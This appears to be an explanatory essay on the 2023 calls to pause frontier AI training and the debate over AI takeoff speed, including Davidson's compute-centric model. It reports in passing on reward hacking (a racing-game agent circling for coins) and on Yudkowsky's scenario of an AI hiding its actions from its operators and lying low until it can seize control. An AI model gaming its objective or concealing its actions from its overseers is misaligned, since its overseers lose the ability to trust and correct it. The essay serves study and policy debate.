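# Does a fast AI takeoff make a pause on frontier training necessary? The arguments of 2023 and what followed

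## What did the pause proposals of 2023 ask for?

A pause on frontier AI training is a halt to building AI systems more capable than the best existing ones, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers for such a halt. Within days, some people had asked for far more than the institute did, and others had argued against any pause.

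Several opponents thought AI could cause a catastrophe but expected a pause to be useless or to make matters worse. Much of their disagreement with supporters was about the speed of takeoff, which is researchers' term for the transition from AI that does a modest share of human intellectual work to AI that exceeds people at nearly all of it. A six-month delay would be a large part of a one-year takeoff but hardly noticeable in a thirty-year one.

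### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the developers could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

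A model such as GPT-4 consists of a very large collection of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each do 10^14 operations a second perform roughly 10^25 in a hundred days.

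The unit matters because the institute had not explained how to measure power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's staff gave a partial answer in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023. They wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the result is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which they did not specify.

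The pause described in the FAQ would still have allowed AI research in general and the use of every system already on the market. Only a handful of developers would have had to stop anything, because only a handful could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. In the letter itself, the institute asked researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and easier to interpret.

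During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help governments set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, mark synthetic media, make companies liable for harm, and fund safety research. The institute conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months, so six months was a minimum. The letter contains no test for when the pause should start or end. The pause was unconditional and would have begun at once, whatever examinations of the existing models showed.

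The institute gave its reasons as questions, asking whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Propaganda and unemployment are familiar worries, but the fear of losing control rests on a technical problem that the letter mentions only in passing.

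The problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers choose what the training rewards, rather than writing those aims into the model line by line, and hope the result is what they had in mind. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a student paper on the people who signed the letter, illustrate the gap with a racing game. An AI system told to maximise its score may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. Andrew Barto, a signatory and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, told them that the designer specifies an objective without knowing beforehand what the best way of meeting it will look like. The result is funny in a game, but people fear loss of control when the system has influence in the world and is too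 capable for anyone to correct it or switch it off.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who presides over the institute, explained the rest of the reasoning six months later in an interview with the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He cited Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should expect to lose control once machines outsmart them. He thought the step from matching people to far exceeding them might be short, because a machine that does AI research better than people can improve its own successors, an idea known as an intelligence explosion. Tegmark pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters then predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of it. Much of the serious argument about pausing concerns takeoffs of about this length, from several months to perhaps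 three years, which can fairly be called "modestly fast".

The institute's staff wrote in the FAQ that they believed the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. As precedents they cited human cloning, changes to the human germline and, above all, recombinant DNA. Biologists had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 they agreed on rules under which the work could resume. The staff answered the worry that other countries would use the pause to overtake by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That is a reasonable answer, but six months may also be too short to make much headway on alignment.

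The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused organisations and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing prize winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Both men signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list of prominent signatories printed with the letter includes the head of one company that trained large models, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, but nobody then working at OpenAI, whose next model was the obvious target.

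Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, but the institute itself counted only 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and, more than three years later, 31,810. Some of the early names were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among them. The institute said that someone had shared the letter before its release date, that pranksters had added names, and that it had since checked the signatories at the top of the list.

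No developer paused. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. In September, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". He told both The Guardian and Semafor that he had never expected them to stop. His main aim had been to let people ask whether to slow down without looking like Luddites, and by that measure he called the letter an overwhelming success. He cited Senate hearings and a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but he did not give the poll's sample or the wording of its question. Tegmark is not a neutral judge of the letter's success. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought AI to legislators' attention anyway, and nobody can say which of the hearings would have taken place without the letter.

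### An option that people had dismissed

Tegmark's remark about respectability makes more sense given that slowing AI down had long been close to a taboo among the people who worried most about it. Katja Grace (2022) described this attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on the AI Impacts website three months before the letter. In her account, her colleagues had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, which they admitted was ambitious. When that proved hard and someone suggested stopping the dangerous machines instead, they called this unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace thought they were holding the two plans to different standards.

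Grace's idea of slowing down was broad. It could mean a general decline in funding, a shift of researchers from riskier to safer work, or a halt to one category of system until there was strong confidence in its safety. The March 2023 letter is closest to the last of these. Grace did not claim to know that any of them was right, though her first guess was a strong "probably". She complained that people had dismissed all of these options without much thought.

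She had collected people's reasons for opposing a slowdown, which included most of the arguments made against one in 2023. Some argued that a slowdown would mostly hold back careful American companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would reach advanced AI first. Others argued that worldwide coordination was hopeless, or that regulators did not understand the technology. Some suggested that fast progress might even be safer, either because it would be smoother or because safety work is most useful just before a dangerous system arrives. If safety work is most useful then, the best plan would be to get as close as possible to such a system and then stop.

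Grace argued against the idea that technology follows a fixed path by listing cases in which people had held back something valuable out of caution. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, with no treaty that she knew of, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. She also thought people wrongly treat any nonzero force as infinite, so that they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. Her examples show that restraint is ordinary. It is harder to say how far they apply to AI, because a government might give up a great deal of power over its rivals by forgoing the most capable AI, whereas it gives up little by forgoing cloning.

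### Demands for a longer stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had written about AI catastrophe for some twenty years, did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a superhuman AI under the conditions of the time. To enforce the moratorium, he argued, states inside the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, and to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that was what it took to reduce the risk of large training runs.

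Readers remembered the air strikes, but Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do what he proposed. He wrote that if they did, he and his partner would think a miracle had happened. He set out the whole demand because he believed that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved an honest account of what stopping it would require. In its letter, the institute wanted six months to prepare for more powerful systems, while Yudkowsky argued in TIME that nobody should build them until people know how to survive them.

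The activist group PauseAI took a similar view of how long a pause should last and campaigned for it with street protests. Holly Elmore, who campaigned alongside the group and led protests at Meta's office in San Francisco, described its supporters' aims in an email that Scott Alexander printed in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten post about a debate on pausing AI. She wrote that most of them wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or governments might put effective rules in place. If alignment turned out to be impossible, at least people would not die in the meantime. A pause for that last reason would have no natural end date. Elmore objected that writers on the subject too easily assume that powerful AI is coming by default and that a pause only delays it.

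In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) argued for a full stop, in the form of a global pause of several decades that governments would set up and enforce. He wrote that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable, and that once such a system exists, they will have very little time to find out before the technology spreads and kills everyone. In his view, they need far more time before it exists to build up a research field and find less opaque approaches to AI.

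This premise led Bensinger to discount the common worry that a pause handicaps the most responsible developers. He argued that a careful company might avoid destroying the world with its own system, but if it cannot safely use that system to stop others from building theirs, it has helped no more than it would have by closing down. He was also wary of fixed thresholds. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation yields a more capable model every year, and a limit that is very likely safe today may be unsafe later. He wanted to leave open a future ban on systems no larger than GPT-4.

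He thought a voluntary pause of a few months was obviously a good idea but nowhere near enough. He was commenting on a post by David Manheim, who could find no account of how a pause of six months or two years would help at all, unless the catastrophe was less than six months or two years away. Manheim argued that companies would keep building infrastructure, collecting data and refining techniques, then combine everything in one jump when the pause ended. Suppose that people have a 50 per cent chance of controlling AI if they get three years of steady progress, but only 10 per cent if they get a two-year pause followed by eighteen hurried months. The pause would then give them six more months but make them much less likely to control AI.

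Manheim's figures are invented for illustration, but they make the disagreement precise. Bensinger replied that on a three-year timeline nobody is going to solve alignment with or without a pause. If the chance of success is already close to zero, a sudden jump can hardly lower it, and governments might step in during the extra six months. Manheim answered that no one can justify being so sure of doom. He also doubted that a pause would lead governments to act, because they respond to alarming events, and fewer of those would occur with progress on hold. So a short pause can look worthwhile or foolish depending on how likely one thinks success is without it, even before considering China or enforcement.

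### The first objections

The first critics to be widely heard did not share the fear of catastrophe. Among them were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models that the institute had cited in support of its letter. In a statement from DAIR (2023), the research organization Gebru had founded, they argued that AI is already causing harm and that the harm comes from the acts of companies. They wrote that firms exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few, that synthetic media are flooding the world, and that power is becoming concentrated among very few people. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from the people who build them.

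The four wanted regulation instead of a pause. They said companies should have to disclose their training data and model architectures, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, such as content moderators, gig workers, migrants and artists, to have a say. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected its view that AI development follows a fixed path and that people can choose only how fast it goes.

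Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related complaint on 29 March in "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". Other critics looked at the motives behind the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and PC Gamer noted that the Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about 3.5 million euros.

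The institute replied in its FAQ that present and future harms both deserve attention and that it had backed several laws and standards aimed at the present ones. That is true, and the letter does ask for liability rules, but the pause itself would have done nothing about the harms on DAIR's list because it exempted every system already in use. Likewise, DAIR's proposed duty to disclose training data would do little to reassure someone who expects people to lose control of AI within a few years. The two camps wanted different things because they disagreed about what AI was about to become.

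Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and LeCun rejected the pause and held a joint online discussion about it in April 2023. They thought that AI was still far from the abilities the institute feared, and that a moratorium would delay useful research without any benefit. At an MIT event that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers should grow more cautious as their systems grew more capable, but said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a six-month ban on larger training runs would have prohibited something OpenAI was not yet doing.

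### Why experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked experts why they had signed the widely criticized proposal. They wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including senior professors of computer science, a philosopher, lawyers and company heads. Their study was a course paper without peer review, and they say the sample is small and skewed, so it cannot show how common any opinion was among the thousands who signed. It is still good evidence that a signature did not mean what newspapers took it to mean.

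Almost none of the signatories interviewed had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they wanted developers or regulators to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at Michigan, thought companies would not stop unless they could trust one another to do the same. The roboticist Alan Winfield was among those addressing regulators, who he said would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not.

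A large majority of them also did not foresee the apocalypse that the institute feared most and warned of in parts of the letter. They talked more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, which are much the same concerns as in the DAIR statement. They shared an unease about haste. Winfield called the release of systems that their makers do not understand "just bad engineering", and Barto said that no civil engineer with a new way of building bridges would put one up and let the public try it.

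A few signatories gave reasons that bear directly on a fast takeoff. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said that engineers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI they might get only one attempt. James Koppel, a software researcher, wanted no system more powerful than GPT-4 ever to be built, because he considered even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity too high. Although the few dozen people in this group had all signed the same text, their positions ranged from better product regulation to a permanent ban.

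### The debate of September 2023

The same spread appeared, with more supporting argument, among people who did accept that AI might end the world. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on pausing at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects the posts, including Manheim's and Bensinger's, Elmore's case for taking the matter to the public, and Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had followed AI risk for years, wrote his summary in October.

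The participants agreed to some extent on what an effective pause would look like. Governments would ban frontier models, for instance those trained with more computation than GPT-4, and leave smaller ones alone or put them under an ordinary regulator. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips and applying the usual diplomatic pressure. The participants disagreed about whether this could be done, whether it would help, and when it should begin and end. Alexander sorted their views into five positions.

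The letter proposed a simple pause, asking companies to stop immediately for six months or somewhat longer. A surgical pause would instead come just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have more advanced models to study, and would last only as long as the leading developers' head start allows. A regulatory pause, which Manheim and Thomas Larsen proposed in different versions, would last until governments have an agency that can test frontier models for danger and refuse permission. Advocates of a total stop, such as Bensinger, expect that a sufficiently capable model could fool the regulator or do damage during testing, and conclude that nobody should build one. Opponents of any pause, such as Belrose, think that alignment research is going well enough and that a halt would disrupt it, hand the lead to less careful countries, or let progress pile up unused and then arrive all at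 once.

Elmore rejected the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one. She wrote in her email that it came from the opponents, and that the protesters mostly wanted a pause long enough to put regulation in place. She has a point, since any position looks weaker when its purpose is left out.

Alexander's oddest observation was that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the simple pause, even though thousands of people, including many of the participants, had signed the letter calling for it. His explanation was that the letter was a compromise so watered down that nobody really supported it, and that everyone had signed to show support for one of the positions it lay between. That fits what Struckman and Kupiec had heard in the spring from a quite different group of people.

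Most of Alexander's participants rejected a six-month pause because they thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large run anyway, which agrees with what Altman had said in April. After six months everyone would be back where they started, except that chips would have improved and any country or company that had ignored the pause would be closer to the front. A pause would give more time for alignment research and political preparation, but they thought one that began immediately and ended on a set date was a poor way to get it. Alexander was willing to try a regulatory or a surgical pause. He wanted a strong one if many countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one that would not put its members behind hostile states. He thought a lot depended on whether better models make alignment research easier. The handful of researchers he had asked told him that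 they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

Looking back on the exchange in a post that Alexander quoted, Manheim said he was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. Many opponents had been attacking something other than what the supporters meant to suggest. He had also changed his mind about what the disagreement was about, and now thought hardly any of it concerned values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most of those who expected it to go badly would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

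## How fast might a takeoff be, and how is its speed measured?

The length of a takeoff depends on when one starts and stops the clock, and researchers have disagreed about both. Some of them time the abilities of AI systems, for instance from the first system that could do a fifth of the world's intellectual work to the first that could do all of it. Others time what AI does to the world, usually by looking at economic growth. The two measures can differ by years, since firms are slow to reorganise around a technology that already works, and a developer might keep its best system for its own research. Tom Davidson, who studied the subject at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

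Speed is also separate from smoothness. A takeoff is discontinuous if a single discovery carries AI from well below human ability to well above it, and such a takeoff must be fast. But a continuous takeoff can also be fast if the small steps come quickly enough, so doubting sudden breakthroughs is not enough reason to expect a slow one. Davidson gave only about a 6 per cent chance to a large discontinuity around the human level, meaning a jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. Assuming no such jump, he still gave about a 15 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than a year.

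### Timing the economy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known economic measure in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes his parallel condition that an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year one.

At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth far faster than the world economy has ever known, followed by even faster growth, so "slow" is a misleading word for this kind of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, growth would go from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without a period of growth at around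 30 per cent. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but gave a fast one about one chance in three.

He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy almost as much. Developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online discussion, Yudkowsky answered the 2018 essay passage by passage. He agreed that there would be precursors but denied that one with 95 per cent of the technology would have even 10 per cent of the effect. He pointed out that no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Some abilities are also useful only above a threshold. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to lie low, and to act only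 once it can hide all of it. Where institutions set the pace, better technology may have no measurable economic effect. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly bring it to patients any sooner.

Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a sufficiently capable system killed everyone within seconds. He expected no period of 3,000 per cent growth, so he thought Christiano had misdescribed the opposing view. His examples show that a near miss is not always nearly as valuable as a success, but they don't show how common such thresholds are in AI. Christiano's prediction requires only that AI be widely useful before it becomes overwhelming.

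People can check Christiano's condition only after world output has doubled, when the answer will matter much less. In 2023 a defender of slow takeoff suggested watching the revenue of large general-purpose AI systems instead. Suppose believers in a fast takeoff expect growth to explode when these systems' annual revenue is somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. He guessed that revenue for 2023 would be about $1 billion, two steps into the range. That would already rule out a third of the possibilities, while a slow takeoff practically requires revenue to pass that point. The odds should therefore shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2, and at $100 billion the total shift would be a factor of three.

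His opponent denied having made any such prediction. He argued that translation alone was supposed to be a $60 billion industry, and that tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s, so no sensible person would have expected ordinary AI to stop short of $1 billion in revenue. That seems right about the first billion, but it becomes less convincing as revenue approaches the trillions, because anyone who expects AI to have little effect before the explosion has to say at some point how much counts as little.

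A takeoff can also count as fast on Christiano's measure simply because AI improves too quickly for firms to use it. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, weaker systems would not be in wide use long enough to double the economy. Measuring how quickly the systems themselves improve is more useful for estimating how long researchers would have to study nearly dangerous ones.

### Davidson's model

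Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* measures the time from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and rearranging its work, even if no firm has done so. The 20 per cent starting point is a choice, and some of the disagreement described below comes from people who would have chosen a different figure.

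The report builds on Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast by Ajeya Cotra of how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and when somebody could afford it. Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at a steady rate, but in Davidson's model AI speeds up that improvement well before it can do everything a person can.

The central quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as many operations and finds methods that need only a tenth as many for the same result, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Davidson assumes that more effective compute produces a more capable model, which can do more of the tasks.

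The FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do 20 per cent of them. His best guess in the report was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. He interpolates between the two ends, so each increase in effective compute adds some tasks. The length of the takeoff then depends on how wide the gap is and how fast developers cross it.

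*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* starts its estimate of takeoff speed from past growth in effective compute, which had risen by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year in the largest training runs over the preceding decade. About 0.5 OOM of that came from more spending on computation, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. In the paper's model, three feedback loops start to change these rates once AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work.

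The first is investment. World output was then about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to pay for labour, so AI that could do 20 per cent of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Developers and chip firms were spending perhaps $120 billion a year on research into AI software and hardware, so investors had room to spend much more. But the extra money would buy less than one might hope, because new researchers take years to train and factories cannot suddenly double the world's supply of chips. In the slides, growth in spending on training runs falls from 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to 0.3.

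The other two loops run through research. AI that does some of the work of chip designers makes computation cheaper, and AI that does some of the work of machine-learning researchers improves algorithms. Both lead to more capable AI. Davidson thought that by the start of the takeoff AI would do at least 20 per cent of the tasks in AI research, which would speed the research up by a factor of about 1.3, and might do 40 per cent, for a factor of about 1.8. These factors are modest because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI does a fifth of the work instantly and people spend all their time on the rest, they finish in four fifths of the time, a speed-up of 1.25. The speed-up becomes large only when AI does nearly all of the work.

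In his middle case, hardware and algorithms improve about twice as fast as before, so effective compute grows by about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the gap by the speed gives the length of the takeoff, and he does this for three cases in his slides.

| Case | Gap | Speed of crossing | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | about 1 OOM | about 2 OOM a year | about 6 months |
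| Median | about 3.5 OOM | about 1.3 OOM a year | about 3 years |
| Conservative | about 8 OOM | about 0.5 OOM a year | about 16 years |

The full model has sixteen main inputs and some fifty lesser ones, and Davidson ran it many times with values drawn from the range he found plausible for each. One important input is how much the tasks AI cannot yet do slow down the rest. If research needs every kind of task, the slow ones will limit overall progress even when most of the others are done a thousand times faster. Davidson then used his own judgement to adjust the results for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps and delays in putting AI to use.

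Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than three months at about 10 per cent, less than a year at about 25 per cent, less than three years at about 50 per cent and less than ten years at about 80 per cent. He warned that further arguments could easily change these probabilities. He also thought it more likely than not that AI far better than people at nearly everything would follow within another twelve months.

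Even within the model, the speed of takeoff depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because there is plenty of computer code to learn from, little of the work involves moving physical objects, and AI researchers can try their tools on their own work first. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, it would be able to do well over 20 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Measuring from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research tasks therefore starts the count earlier, with no change in the technology. The chance of finishing within three years is about 30 per cent on this measure, compared with about 50 per cent for the economy's tasks.

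### A worked example

Suppose the gap is 2 OOM. If effective compute grows at its old rate of 1 OOM a year, the takeoff lasts two years. If automated research makes progress five times as fast throughout, effective compute grows at 5 OOM a year and the takeoff lasts about five months. If the fivefold speed-up arrives only halfway through the gap, the first OOM still takes a year and the second takes about two and a half months, for a total of just over fourteen months. A short takeoff therefore requires AI to speed up research substantially near the beginning, when it can do the smallest share of that research.

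Davidson expected an average speedup of less than a factor of five. In his slides he called it plausible that hardware and algorithms would improve at two to three times the old rate during the crossing of the gap, and in his simulations automation shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. A five-month takeoff is possible in his model, but only if the gap is narrow and research is fast.

Davidson's model can also be compared with Christiano's definition, because Davidson calculated how fast the economy would be growing before full automation. In the median case, world output is growing fast enough to double in 8.4 years when full automation is five years away. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years two years before full automation and to 0.7 years one year before. On these figures, it is a close call whether a complete four-year doubling would occur before the first one-year doubling.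 The growth rates are on the high side, because the model assumes that AI is put to work as soon as it exists.

Davidson did not believe that assumption. He expected that if AI systems were aligned, people would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 per cent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 per cent, although AI would become capable of that wider use in only about three. Workers would resist, regulators would hesitate, and most people would want to keep some decisions for themselves. If the systems were not aligned, they could become able to take control, and try to, before they had much visible effect. He gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it was capable of disempowering humanity. His view of economic growth as a warning was therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than one might expect from his smooth curves.

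His model also partly settles a dispute over wording. Christiano had said that AI has a larger impact sooner in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky found this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later than he does. For a given difficulty of building AI that can do everything, a longer takeoff means that helpful AI appears earlier and speeds up the remaining progress. In the model, shortening the takeoff by two years delays its end by about three. But people who expect a fast takeoff usually also think full automation is easier to reach, so they expect everything to come sooner.

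That link between difficulty and speed strongly affects the results. Davidson's middle estimate was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training runs of 2022 used about 10^24. If the requirement were around 10^31 instead, he would put about 40 per cent on a takeoff of less than a year and 70 per cent on less than three. In *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Lukas Gloor (2023) relied on the 70 per cent figure, arguing that the Metaculus forecasts of the time implied a requirement of no more than 10^31. One early user of the model entered about 3 × 10^29 operations, a gap of two orders of magnitude and better returns to software research. In the resulting projection, AI did 4 per cent of the tasks in AI research in 2024, 32 per cent in 2026 and all of them by the middle of 2028. The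 three-year median thus results mostly from Davidson's belief, in early 2023, that human-level AI was very hard to build.

### How wide is the gap?

The gap affects the result as much as anything else in the model, but nobody can measure it because nobody has trained a system capable of full automation. It cannot be wider than the distance between existing systems and full automation. Davidson's figures put that distance at 12 OOM in 2022, and he subtracted 3 because AI seemed to be a long way from doing 20 per cent of tasks. That left him with a range of 1 to 9 OOM, and he thought values around 4 were the most likely. A reviewer of the report called the gap probably the most important input and complained that some of the evidence for its size rested on category errors.

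Much of the case for a narrow gap comes from comparing brains. A human brain has about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's. If chimpanzees could not do 20 per cent of human cognitive work even if evolution had prepared them for it, then tripling the size of the brain would be enough to cross the whole gap. Developers who triple the size of a model usually triple the amount of training data too, so the larger model takes about nine times as much computation, or roughly 1 OOM. Differences among people also suggest a narrow gap. A brain 10 per cent larger is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Extending that relation to a brain three times the size, which is far outside the data, gives a difference of about 60 points.

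In the EA Forum debate of September 2023, one commenter gave a 70 per cent probability to a gap of between 0.5 and 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOM). He based this largely on how little human and chimpanzee brains differ in size, which he found striking, and thought evolution had left little room for special machinery that only people have. At the median speed in Davidson's slides, developers would cross a gap in that range in between five months and two years.

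The usual counterargument, which Christiano made, is that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Our ancestors lived for a very long time in a way that rewarded intelligence, and this must have improved much about their brains besides size. An animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain and our evolutionary history might do a good deal of human work. If so, the comparison exaggerates what a larger brain achieves, and the gap is wider than it looks.

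Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not optimize people for usefulness either, at least not in the relevant sense. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain also enabled them to build nuclear power stations. He inferred that a fairly small design change can produce many abilities at once, and that AI developers might find such a change. Christiano replied that developers, unlike evolution, constantly aim for usefulness, so they should find the intermediate gains that evolution missed.

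In *continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo looked for a way to test this. If evolution merely missed the intermediate gains, then in many species, including chimpanzees, a relatively short period of selection for the beginnings of culture should produce something useful, without a bigger brain or better social skills. He had in mind perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection, far less than the time that separates chimpanzees from us. Nobody can run the experiment, but the question is narrower than whether evolution resembles engineering.

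The commenter gave the counterargument some weight, allowing that chimpanzees bred for the modern economy might do about 20 per cent of its tasks, but he did not extend this to smaller-brained primates or rodents. He also asked why, if selection had fitted all people so well for useful work, those with the lowest measured intelligence find it so hard to get and keep a job. This is suggestive, but a person may be able to do most of a job's tasks and still fail at the job, because it requires doing all of them to a standard that other people set.

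AI does not fit very well on the single scale of intelligence, from chimpanzees to people, that both sides of the argument about brains assume. It learns from far more text than anyone could read, it never tires, and it does best where data are plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. These advantages may let it do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks while it is still a long way from doing the rest. Similarly, Davidson noted that machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of the work that people did in 1700, most of it on farms, without bringing anyone close to automating everything. He also estimated that the easiest and hardest of the tests that developers then used for language models were about 4 orders of magnitude apart, and real work varies more than tests do.

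This unevenness is a better guide than brain size to Davidson's gap, because the gap depends on how far apart different abilities arrive.

The commenter also answered this by arguing that the 20 per cent mark hardly matters, since simple tools might automate a fifth of all tasks without being close to anything dangerous. He feared the point at which AI becomes reliable enough to be a great general assistant, which he thought was only a tiny step from being a great chief executive. Gloor likewise expected a phase transition. If they are right, the dangerous part of Davidson's gap could be very short even if the whole gap is wide.

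### After AI can do the research

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson discussed what happens once AI can do all the cognitive work of an AI laboratory. The computing power used for training would then be enough to run an enormous number of copies. In one of his illustrations, a training run of 10^32 operations lasts four months, which takes hardware that does about 10^25 operations a second. A tenth of that hardware could run 100 million AI researchers at 10^16 operations a second each.

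He thought this might make software progress ten times as fast. Algorithms had been improving by about 0.4 OOM a year. At that pace they would improve by 4 OOM in a year without additional chips, which is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

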